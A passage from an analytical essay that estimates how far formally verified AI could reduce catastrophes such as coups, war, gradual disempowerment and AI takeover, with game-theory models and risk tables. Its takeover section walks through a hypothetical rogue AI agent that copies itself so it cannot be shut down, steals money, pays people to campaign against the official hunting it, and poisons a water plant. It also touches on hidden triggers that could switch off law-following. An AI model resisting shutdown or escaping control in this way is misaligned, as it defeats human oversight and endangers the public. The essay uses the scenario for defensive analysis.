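- They withdraw from any operation inside the country after 48 hours unless parliament renews it.

The gatekeepers reject the order, and nobody can bribe them or threaten their families. In this case verified AI does better than human soldiers, who have often obeyed such orders.

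An unlawful specification could be shorter than a lawful one. It could require every machine to carry out any order signed with the president's key, and let no other key cancel the order or change the rule. Engineers could prove that a system meets this specification too, probably with less work. The checking program would accept both proofs, because it only compares a system with its specification. The unlawful system might also be provably safe from hackers and never fire on its own side, so it could pass every technical test that supporters of verified AI set for critical settings.

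A verified robot army would also be more dangerous than an unverified one. Without proofs, a president trying to seize power would have to worry that a general-purpose model might refuse orders, that a technician had hidden a back door, or that the machines would fail when needed. Verification removes these worries. Verifying the AI that runs a power grid creates no comparable problem, because operators, customers and government all want the voltage to stay within its limits, even if they disagree about whose power to cut first.

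### Rules that bind the commander

Legal scholars have proposed using the law as the specification. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, contrast law-following AI with "AI henchmen", which obey their principal even when ordered to commit a crime. They discuss a scenario from a dissent by US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in which a president orders navy commandos to assassinate a rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but nobody can meaningfully punish an AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that people may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves, and that the threat of being disabled might not deter such agents anyway. AI agents would therefore have to be designed to respect the law.

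O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to fund government AI agents only if the government first shows, by a specified method, that the agents refuse to break core constitutional and criminal laws. They feel most strongly about domestic uses such as surveillance, prosecution and policing. Law has advantages over ethics as a specification for AI behavior. According to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, it comes from a small set of authoritative sources, is usually more precise than moral principles, and has established ways to settle disputes.

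The proposal is hard to combine with mathematical proof. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan rely on the ability of modern models to read laws in ordinary language, including vague ones. Nobody can yet verify that ability, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves ask how anyone could rule out a secret phrase that makes an agent stop following the law. A provable rule, such as the ban on entering parliament, covers only a few acts that engineers can define by place, time and signature. A leader could obey the ban and arrest the members at home. The ban could also delay a rescue if terrorists attacked the building and captured the speaker.

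Another weakness is that someone has to decide what the law means. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list the American president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch as an open constitutional question for their proposal, so a president might claim the right to define the law that should restrain the office. Courts are also slow. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months after the night his soldiers had to choose whether to obey him. A leader with a loyal majority in the legislature can also change the law first, and a law-following AI would then help him.

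Splitting control of the specification would address some of this. Suppose any change needs signatures from three of five people: the president, the defence minister, the speaker of parliament, the chief justice and the head of the electoral commission. Engineers could prove that no machine loads a new specification without three valid signatures. But a president usually appoints the defence minister, so he would need only one more signature. If a war killed three of the five, nobody could change a faulty rule. Any emergency procedure that solved this problem would also give a plotter the best way to take control of the specification.

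Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, access to the strongest systems for several independent groups, and government purchases from several suppliers. Buying from several suppliers protects well against one disloyal company, but it would protect much less against a president if every supplier had to prove compliance with the same specification, written by his government.

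### What the 2026 dispute over military AI showed

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes a February 2026 dispute over who sets the rules. Anthropic had just published a "constitution" to guide its Claude models. The document tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and told *Time* magazine that models for the American military would not necessarily be trained on it.

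The Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never publicly done to an American company before. Anthropic sued. Soon afterwards, American forces still used Claude in their strikes on Iran, for intelligence assessment, target identification and battle simulation. Abiri, who relies on press reports up to March, writes that Claude was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove.

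"All lawful purposes" leaves the customer to judge what is lawful, so it falls short of a law-following specification. The limits that Anthropic defended were in a contract, but Abiri concludes that only public institutions can do this work. Claude's reported role was advisory, so a rule requiring proofs only for AI that moves or fires weapons would not have covered it.

On 30 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. In June, Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement in the military, but neither had passed by late November.

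Police forces mostly use AI to inform officers. Since 2024, American departments have been able to buy software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan describe a more automated future in which one agent applies for a search warrant and hacks the suspect's devices, and another prepares the prosecution. If agents chose whose taxes to audit, they could single out a leader's opponents without leaving any record of a decision to do so. The system itself would cause this harm, but proving that it does not target opponents would require a formal definition of political discrimination.

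### False alarms and automatic retaliation

War can kill far more people than any coup. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. AI could contribute to such a war through false warnings, autonomous weapons, or advice that pushes leaders to act before they understand the situation.

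On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and investigators later attributed it to sunlight reflecting off clouds. An automatic system that passed on every alarm meeting its formal criteria would have reported an attack. A proof that the system applied those criteria correctly would not have prevented this unless its world model included such reflections.

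Even an excellent warning system would give mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose a system never misses a real attack and wrongly reports one once in a million hours, which is about a 0.9% chance each year. If the chance of a real surprise attack is 0.1% a year, about nine alarms in ten are false. A specification can limit the error rate, but the decision to retaliate also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which engineers can't derive from the physics of satellites.

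Proofs are much more useful for keeping AI away from the launch system. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, lists proposed safeguards: physical isolation of launch systems from networks that run AI, one-way data links to command centres, and two-key mechanical locks. Engineers could prove that the software around such links never carries a command in the wrong direction. But a mechanical lock needs no such proof, so verification adds little where older safeguards already work.

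Some leaders may want less human control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to retaliate deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it, and the enemy may doubt that a person would give the order after the war is lost. To address part of this problem, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed. A government that could show its enemies a proof that it would retaliate automatically would have a very credible threat, but a false alarm could then start a war that no one could stop.

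Weapons that respond to one another create the same difficulty as trading programs. Two navies in a narrow strait might each have armed drones proven to fire only when fired upon, and then within two seconds. If a faulty sensor on one drone registers a shot that never happened, that drone fires, the other side's drones reply, and dozens of drones are fighting before an officer on either side has read the first message. Apart from the sensor error, every drone would have kept to its specification. No one controls a battlefield the way an exchange controls its market, so the two navies would have to agree on a pause in advance, and each would need some way to confirm that the software it was shown is what the other's drones run.

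General-purpose models may also give aggressive advice. Pravda.Ru reports that, in research from King's College London, advanced AI models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95% of simulated crises. The models were playing a game, so the result is a poor guide to how often they would push a real leader towards war. If an AI adviser did contribute to a war, the risk would pass through the command system, because the order to attack would go through it. But a gatekeeper that checked whether the order was authentic would let it through.

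Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 argument that AI in nuclear command brings opportunities as well as risks. For example, faster analysis might give a leader more time to decide and so reduce the pressure to launch on the first warning. Whether leaders would use the extra time to wait is uncertain.

### Promises of human control

The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use them. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025, number 80/23, urges governments to leave nuclear command entirely to people and to make sure that AI can't start a strike by itself. The resolution isn't binding, and Pravda.Ru reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it, because they considered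 its language too vague.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. On television the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first wording would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the second would allow thousands of such choices without it once a person had approved the operation.

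The Chinese account is more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Earlier that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide*, 2026).

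Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. A rule that only requires a human to be "involved" is weak, because a system could provably comply by waiting for approval from an officer who has ten seconds to decide on a recommendation he can't check. A stronger rule could require two people, a minimum time to decide and access to the raw sensor data. Engineers could specify and verify all three requirements, but they can't prove that the two people will judge independently.

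### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Labour receives around 60% of American GDP, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need human police. If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments lose that reason to keep people prosperous and content.

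The process could happen through ordinary decisions. Companies replace staff with AI because their competitors do, and wages fall as a share of income. Tax revenue then comes mostly from the profits of AI companies, so governments listen to those companies more than to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes these steps harder to reverse. At first, people might be richer than ever but have little say. In the worst case, they might no longer be able to afford food, land and energy.

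Verified AI can do very little here, because even if every bank, tax office and employer ran an AI that provably met its specification, people would still lose influence through the systems' combined effect. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. One of them, Ammann of ARIA, supports verified AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and the product of many AI systems. Much of the remedy it proposes concerns how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

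Only a small part of the slow route runs through designated deployments, mainly where soldiers and police use force for the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police restrain governments because they can refuse orders and because a government can't risk antagonising them. Automating their jobs would remove that restraint even if no one was planning a coup. A specification that requires police robots to act lawfully could restore part of it.

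*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technical progress. Voters might also demand redistribution before they lose the power to get it. Both objections affect how much weight the slow route deserves.

### Values, and when a proof makes things worse

These values, too, are judgements.

| Part of the pathway | *s*, low | *s*, high | *d*, low | *d*, high |
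|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power by people | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| War | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

For seizures of power, the low value of *s* applies if most plotters succeed through persuasion, hacking, legal changes or their own weapons. The high value applies if they nearly always need the state's soldiers, police or officials, and regulators designate all three. For war, *s* is low if AI makes conflict more likely mainly through politics, such as a race in which one country attacks before its rival pulls ahead. It is high if most of the risk comes from warning systems, command systems and weapons, and the designation includes advisory tools. Displacement is lowest for accidental wars, as it is for other accidents.

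If the three parts have equal weight, *s* for the whole pathway is between 0.2 and 0.6. That is higher than for takeover under the narrow definition, but a high *s* doesn't imply a large benefit here, because *e* can be negative.

Suppose, as an invented example, that verification prevents 60% of seizures of power where parliament and courts control the specification, and increases them by 40% where the leader controls it. If a quarter of the risk is in countries of the first kind, *e* is 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.4 = −0.15, so full adoption would raise the risk from seizures that run through state systems by 15%, before displacement. With these numbers, verification does net harm once more than 60% of the risk is in countries where the leader controls the specification. That could easily happen even if most countries have strong courts, because the leaders most likely to attempt a coup are also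 the most likely to insist on writing the specification.

Verified AI would raise the risk most where one person can write or change the specification alone and the system replaces people who could have refused orders, or where a proof makes automatic retaliation credible. A reader's comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies another effect, which is harder to assess. A plotter who replaces people with AI has to trust it, because misaligned systems could then easily seize power for themselves. Proof that the AI will obey would reduce that danger, but it would also remove one of the plotter's better reasons not to attempt a coup.

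## What verified AI could prevent outside the systems it runs

Supporters of verified AI think it could reduce the risk from cyberattacks and takeovers even though *s* is low for both. They hope it will make the rest of the world harder for a dangerous AI agent to damage, even if a proof about a power grid's controller can't stop an agent on a rented server. They also hope it might persuade governments and companies to hold back the most dangerous agents until those defenses are in place. The direct share leaves out both effects because they would happen outside the deployments that verified AI runs.

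### Fifteen years of restraint

Dalrymple gave the most ambitious version of this answer in early 2024, in the first thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. He argued that current methods can't establish that a powerful AI is safe, because testers ask a finite number of questions, and users will ask others or link many copies of a model together in untested ways. He proposed that, for a limited period, people use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Verified AI would then earn money in settings such as grids and supply chains, and help build defences against "rogue AIs", systems that no one controls. Once the defences were good enough, people could release superhuman agents without the restriction.

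The plan had four conditions:

- Researchers can find a feasible way to build such systems.
- One eventual use of the systems is to defend humanity well enough to bring the risk from rogue AI down to an acceptable level.
- This takes less than 15 years.
- In the meantime, verified AI yields more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI would.

Dalrymple argued that if scientists around the world came to believe all four, rival powers could rationally agree to follow this path. He called this his "most aspirational" theory of change and supported it with a small game-theory model.

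### A game for two AI powers

Two players, such as two countries, each choose between a safe design and a mainstream one. The safe design keeps the strongest AI inside verified systems until the defences are ready. The players are in a race, and the winner gets more. A player who wins with mainstream AI gets a payoff of 1 if there is no accident. If either player causes an accident, both get 0.

Dalrymple chose the other numbers as follows:

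- The probability of an accident is 50% with mainstream AI and 0.6% with safe design.
- A player who chooses safe design alone has a 5% chance of winning the race.
- Losing to a rival whose mainstream AI works leaves the loser with 10% of the winner's value. Losing to a safe rival leaves 99%, because he assumes that a safe system would serve many countries.

Two variables remain. T is the number of years until the defences are ready, and α₀ is the economic value retained, the fraction of mainstream AI's returns that safe design earns during those years. A formula combines them into the fraction of all present and future value that a safe player keeps:

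α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here γ is 1/1.0533, so each year's returns count about 5% less than the previous year's. The 5.33% was the main short-term US interest rate at the time. With T at 10 years and α₀ at 16.9%, γᵀ is about 0.595, and α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 66%. A player who holds back for a decade therefore keeps about two thirds of the value, mainly because most of the value comes after the decade ends.

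These numbers give the following payoffs.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| You choose safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| You choose mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51 comes mostly from a 95% chance of winning the race, halved by the risk of an accident. The 0.08 is low because a player who holds back alone usually loses the race and still faces the risk of the rival's accident.

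You do best by matching your rival's choice, whether that is safe design (0.66 against 0.51) or mainstream (0.28 against 0.08). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* explains.

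### Three regions and a point called success

Dalrymple's chart has T on one axis and α₀ on the other, and its regions correspond to different games. In the region he calls deadlock, each player would rather have both race than both hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma region, both would be better off if both held back, but each gains by breaking an agreement to do so. In the stag hunt region, holding back is rational for a player who expects the rival to hold back too.

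| Point | T | α₀ | Both safe | Mainstream against a safe rival | Both mainstream | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Current perception", 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 | Deadlock |
| Invented example | 20 years | 6% | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| "Perception after a successful programme" | 13 years | 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |
| "Reality after a successful programme" | 10 years | 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |

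Dalrymple published the payoffs in the last row, and the others follow from his formulas. He gives three different values for α₀ at this last point: 16.9% in the text, 16.6% in the caption of another chart in the same document, and 20% in his written description of the main chart.

The difference has no effect on the result. If T is 10 years, the formula produces a stag hunt even if verified AI earns nothing in the meantime. With no earnings, the game remains a stag hunt up to a T of about 13 years, and earnings of 5% extend that to a little over 14. At 15 years, verified AI would have to earn almost 9%, so "under 15 years" and "over 5%" together don't quite guarantee a stag hunt. In the model, modest earnings give the players about one extra year, and the result depends almost entirely on how soon the defences are ready.

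### What the game assumes

The accident probability matters more than the earnings. Dalrymple chose 50% as the "minimally confident" value for an event that either happens or doesn't, not as an estimate. At the success point, the game is a stag hunt only if the players believe that mainstream AI has more than about a 34% chance of ending in an accident. Below that, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma and each player gains by defecting. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment this century, and most governments are probably less worried. The comparison is rough because the survey didn't ask about a world in which everyone chooses mainstream AI.

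The threshold is much lower for patient players. It falls to about 9% when Dalrymple uses a discount rate of 1% a year, which he calls a "distant future" rate. A government that cares about the next century could therefore be in a stag hunt while a company that has to repay investors is in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises the tendency to take the prisoner's dilemma for granted in discussions of AI. By Dalrymple's formulas, either description can be right, depending on what the players believe and how long they can wait.

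Even in a stag hunt, each player needs to trust the other. At the success point, a player is better off choosing safe design only if it is at least 57% sure that its rival will too. At 13 years and 6%, it has to be 87% sure. A small improvement in the economics won't produce that much trust between rivals, but a reliable way to check on each other might.

The 0.6% is the most important number for estimating how much catastrophe verified AI could prevent. It means that safe design removes nearly 99% of the accident risk, including the risk after everyone has released unrestricted agents. Dalrymple put this figure into the model as an input, so evidence for it would have to come from the defences themselves.

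### ARIA changes course

The first programme included a large machine-learning project, in which ARIA planned to fund one British institution with very strong security to train AI that could build world models and find proofs. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the funding round. In an interview ARIA published, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that the abilities the project was meant to develop would soon appear without it, and that he would probably have selected no team. He had told this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping it immediately.

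ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into tools for writing and checking proofs. In May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new thesis in which she gave up the original route to international agreement, because she thought a timely consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The new aim is resilience, a society that is harder to damage whether or not other people hold back. Ammann starts with cybersecurity, where she sees an urgent need and can build on the HACMS results. Dalrymple gave similar reasons and added that engineers get results faster in information technology than in physical systems.

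The new plan is less ambitious than the first. If the first had worked, it would have reduced the number of dangerous agents in the world, and so could have lowered the risk from almost every pathway at once. The new plan is meant to limit what dangerous agents can do, on the assumption that they will exist. How much it prevents depends on what an agent has to do to cause a catastrophe.

### An agent that nobody controls

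Suppose a developer loses control of an AI agent in 2028 and a copy of it is running on rented servers. The agent wants to stay running and to gain enough power that people can't shut it down. Its attack has five steps:

1. It finds an unknown flaw in a remote-access program that 3,000 companies use, and gets into 400 of them.
2. It copies itself onto their computers, so that closing its rented account no longer stops it.
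3. It logs in with a finance clerk's stolen password and pays false invoices from companies it has set up.
4. It uses the money to hire people online, who campaign against the official in charge of finding it.
5. It gets into a city's water plant and raises the chlorine dose to a poisonous level, as a warning to anyone still looking.

Nobody designated the 400 companies as high-stakes, and the water plant's own AI did nothing wrong. For the direct share, the plant counts only as a target unless a gatekeeper checks every command to its pumps.

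### Guardrails around harmful actions

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that an AI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. In their view, people don't need to understand the AI if they require a safety proof for each action it recommends and limit the possible actions with "guardrails" built into physical, digital and social systems. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that merely turns out to be safe from one that humanity is extremely confident is safe, and they think provable safety is the only way to guarantee the second.

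Supporters have suggested computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesis machines that can't make certain pathogens. They have also suggested AI chips that work only in one place, for a limited time, or until someone switches them off remotely. The chips are the most interesting example because they would constrain the dangerous AI itself, wherever it runs, and not just its targets.

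| Step | Proof that would help | What the agent could try instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flaw in the remote-access program | The program has no flaw of that kind | A flaw in other software, or a stolen password |
| 2. Copies on company computers | Their chips run only approved AI | Older computers, or rented ones in another country |
| 3. False invoices | No large payment leaves without a second person's approval | Smaller payments, or deceiving the second person |
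| 4. Paid campaign | None | |
| 5. Chlorine dose | No command can raise the dose above a safe maximum | A plant without this limit |

The argument works best at step 5, where a short rule about the pump is enough and applies equally to the agent, a careless employee and the plant's own AI. The argument also works at step 1, because an agent can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist.

It is weaker at the middle steps. A computer that nobody can enter without the right credentials will let the agent in at step 3, because the agent has them. At step 4 there is no harmful action to block. Paying people to write about an official is legal in many countries, and a rule to stop the agent would have to distinguish its campaign from an ordinary political one. Nobody has a formal model of a city's politics that could support such a rule, although Tegmark and Omohundro believe that people can model social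 systems precisely too.

### What the critics say is left over

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing program, supports formal verification as one of several safety methods but objects to the idea that verified tools could replace generally capable AI. He thinks they will perform worse than machine learning at the things it does best, leaving "a residual" of unverified AI whose risks somebody still has to work out how to handle. He also thinks a world of AI tools without agents would be unstable, because a short loop of code can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action and carrying out the answer.

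The agent in the example is part of this residual. A proof about the water plant only makes step 5 fail at that plant. It doesn't change the agent's goals, its knowledge or the number of copies that exist. Hatfield-Dodds is right about this, and supporters who treat the number of verified systems as a measure of safety from AI in general are mistaken.

His criticism of verified DNA machines is less convincing. He thinks proving that a sequence is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro has replied that in his and Tegmark's proposal, a safety board, not the machine, would approve a list of harmless sequences. Engineers would only have to prove that the machine makes nothing else, which is much easier than proving that a sequence is safe.

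*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects more broadly that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. Its example is the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers checked that the lander's software would run as designed, but they had no proof that it would land. According to an analysis the paper cites, software causes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80%. Similarly, removing the flaw at step 1 of the five steps would close one way in, but an attacker could still use the stolen password.

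Dickson also argues that proofs about physical machines would be worth so much money that we would already have examples if they were practical. That was a good argument in 2024, when people had to write most proofs by hand, but it gets weaker as AI makes proofs easier to write. He expected AI to become good enough at this only when it was too late to help. He may be right, because an AI that can verify the water plant's software can probably also find flaws in software that nobody has verified.

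### Ammann's reply

Ammann answered these critics in 2025 and conceded that the approach doesn't solve all of AI risk, that it suits systems scientists understand well, and that it isn't promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. These concessions rule out step 4 and most of step 3.

She disagreed about world models. A model doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. The water plant's model only has to show that the chlorine in any pipe can't exceed a certain level, not predict the amount in each one. Engineers can often establish that limit from the size of the pump and the flow of water. This answers Dickson's objection for many machines, but not for viruses or voters.

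She argued mainly that narrow applications can still matter a great deal if they protect critical infrastructure, because a rogue person or rogue AI could then do much less damage. She also thought the same methods could produce many narrow applications, which together would cover a lot.

In the example, steps 1 and 5 support Ammann, and steps 3 and 4 support the critics. Step 2 depends on chips that hardly anyone has. After a successful resilience programme, the agent would still have copies, money and human helpers, but it would find it harder to break into companies and couldn't poison the city. Whether that prevents a catastrophe depends on whether the agent needs physical force or can win through commerce and politics alone, as it does for takeovers in general.

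### Cheaper secure software for everyone

If AI makes proofs cheap, companies can buy secure software without using verified AI themselves. The remote-access program in the example would be safer for all 3,000 companies, including those with no interest in AI safety. Ammann pointed out that AI that finds flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, while a proof removes the flaw permanently.

seL4 and HACMS are strong evidence that people can build such software, but the evidence that it will become cheap is weaker. Ammann cited miniF2F, a set of mathematics competition problems in a form that computers can check, on which the best AI's success rate rose from 26% to 63% in about a year. Competition problems have short, exact statements, while the requirements for a hospital's billing system are long, and some are known only to its users.

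People would also have to check what the proofs prove. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they will need to read carefully. If AI agents can verify 1,000 components a day but a team can review only 20 specifications, human review limits the pace. She also warns that the benefit depends on the AI models' reliability, and that it is uncertain whether leading models will remain steerable through 2030.

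ARIA's open-source tools could also make AI misuse easier. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use them to train their next models, because a proof checker is hard to cheat. A program has to be correct in every case, whereas a model can pass a set of tests by exploiting gaps in them. But models trained this way would probably be better programmers in general, including when they work for attackers. In the first thesis, Dalrymple warned that success in the machine-learning project would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" and therefore wanted its results kept secret. ARIA has cancelled that project, but better general-purpose models could cause the same problem.

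### Defence

Defence means systems that people build specifically to protect themselves from AI they don't control, such as the limit on the water plant's pump. It covers cases where a deployment is only a target, which make up most of the cyberattack pathway. The best evidence is again HACMS, but its engineers rebuilt the vehicles' critical software before the attackers tried to break in. Nobody has tested whether hardening many old systems would reduce the total harm from agents that can look for the systems that weren't hardened.

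Ammann's most ambitious proposal concerns biology. She argued that one could guarantee a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair would let the virus in. DNA companies could use this check to flag dangerous fragments. Researchers would prepare an antibody against each one in advance, and companies would refuse to make any fragment for which no antibody works. Monitoring stations would look for the flagged fragments in the environment, and clinics would make the antibody against any that appeared.

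This would protect people even from a pathogen made in a secret laboratory, which no check at a supplier can do. But the check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledged that the whole system is too hard for current technology. It is still a research proposal, so it gives no reason to lower an estimate of biological risk.

### Agreement among states

Verified AI could help states agree by reducing what they give up through restraint, as it does in Dalrymple's game. It could also help because proofs let rivals check each other without trusting each other. Ammann gave the example of a certificate that a data centre has used no more than an agreed amount of computing power to train a model. The owner could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the certificate is true without revealing anything else about the model. Dalrymple wanted ARIA's tools to be public and free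 of patent restrictions partly so that countries could check certificates from one another's AI systems.

In the game, such checks would matter more than extra earnings, because they directly affect whether a player can be 57% or 87% sure of the rival. But a certificate covers only the data centres that a country has declared, so satellites and spies would still be needed to find secret ones. The owner of a chip can also take it apart, so somebody has to prove or confirm by inspection that the hardware still does what the certificate assumes.

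The evidence that any of this will happen is poor. The game is an argument about incentives, with no data on what governments believe. Ammann, who has good reason to want an agreement, now thinks a timely one is less likely. After Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI, neither government explained how their agreement would work.

Agreement still belongs in any estimate, because it is the only one of these effects that would reduce the number of dangerous agents and so reduce risk across the whole takeover pathway. Suppose verified AI raised the chance of a lasting agreement by 2 percentage points, and the agreement would prevent 80% of all expected catastrophe. Total expected catastrophe would then fall by 1.6%, even without any proofs about grids or laboratories. Both assumptions are invented, and a sceptic could reasonably set the increase in the chance of agreement at zero.

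## An estimate of the share

Combining the pathways requires a weight for each one and values for the formula's other four inputs. Surveys support some of the weights, but the other numbers are judgements. Readers who disagree with a number can replace it and recalculate the share.

### Three sets of weights

The takeover-led weights come from the August 2020 survey of safety researchers. Its mean estimates, which unlike its medians add up to 100%, were 49% for the three misalignment scenarios together, 26% for war and deliberate misuse, and 25% for "other". In one misalignment scenario, with a mean of 18%, AI systems pursue easily measured goals until people have permanently lost some of their influence. That is closer to gradual disempowerment than to takeover, which leaves 31% for takeover. At least a few of the "other" answers described variations on the listed scenarios, so it seems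 reasonable to spread the 25% over those scenarios in proportion to their means. The weights are then 41% for takeover, 24% for gradual disempowerment, and 35% for war and misuse. The division of that 35% between war and the kinds of misuse is a judgement.

The accident-led weights follow the Forecasting Research Institute's ranking of causes for events with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The percentages are a judgement, with 30% each for infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, 20% for military systems, and 10% each for transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. Transport accidents are counted with the other accidents. Takeover gets no weight because the published ranking doesn't mention it, but the panel answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and might rank it higher now.

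No survey of causes supports the seizure-led weights. They suit someone who thinks a leader with an obedient robot army is more likely than a misaligned AI to end self-government.

| Pathway | Takeover-led | Accident-led | Seizure-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in critical settings | 0% | 40% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks | 3% | 30% | 5% |
| Biological weapons, novices | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Biological weapons, well-resourced groups | 7% | 4% | 8% |
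| Takeover by AI agents | 41% | 0% | 20% |
| Seizure of power by people | 6% | 0% | 35% |
| War | 17% | 20% | 15% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 24% | 0% | 10% |
| Basis | Survey means, with misuse and war divided by judgement | Survey ranking, with percentages by judgement | Judgement |

### Adoption, effectiveness and displacement

Adoption, *a*, ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 on every pathway. The one precedent for the high value is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA companies that voluntarily screen an estimated 80% of global DNA synthesis, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024). Since attackers will look for the other 20%, screening would have to cover more than 80% of the market to cover 80% of the risk.

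The ranges for *s* and *d* come from the analysis of each pathway. For accidents, *d* runs from 0 to 0.1.

| Pathway | *s* (judgement) | *e* (judgement) | *d* (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in critical settings | 0.5–0.9 | 0.3–0.8 | 0–0.1 |
| Cyberattacks | 0.05–0.4 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.3–0.9 |
| Biological weapons, novices | 0.3–0.8 | 0.05–0.25 | 0.2–0.7 |
| Biological weapons, well-resourced groups | 0.05–0.4 | 0.05–0.25 | 0.6–0.95 |
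| Takeover by AI agents | 0.05–0.4 | 0.05–0.35 | 0.5–0.95 |
| Seizure of power by people | 0.3–0.8 | Depends on who controls the specification | 0.3–0.9 |
| War | 0.3–0.9 | 0–0.3 | 0.1–0.8 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0–0.1 | 0–0.2 | 0.8–0.95 |

For accidents, *e* is low if most of the harm comes from conditions outside the world model or from certified trading programs that crash a market together. For cyberattacks, it is low if intruders can usually steal the override or falsify the readings. The values for biology count only what a proof adds to ordinary screening. Payments and purchases that look legitimate limit *e* for takeover. For war, *e* is zero if mechanical locks and two-person rules already provide the protection that a proof would. The range for war also ignores proofs that retaliation is automatic, which could make *e* negative.

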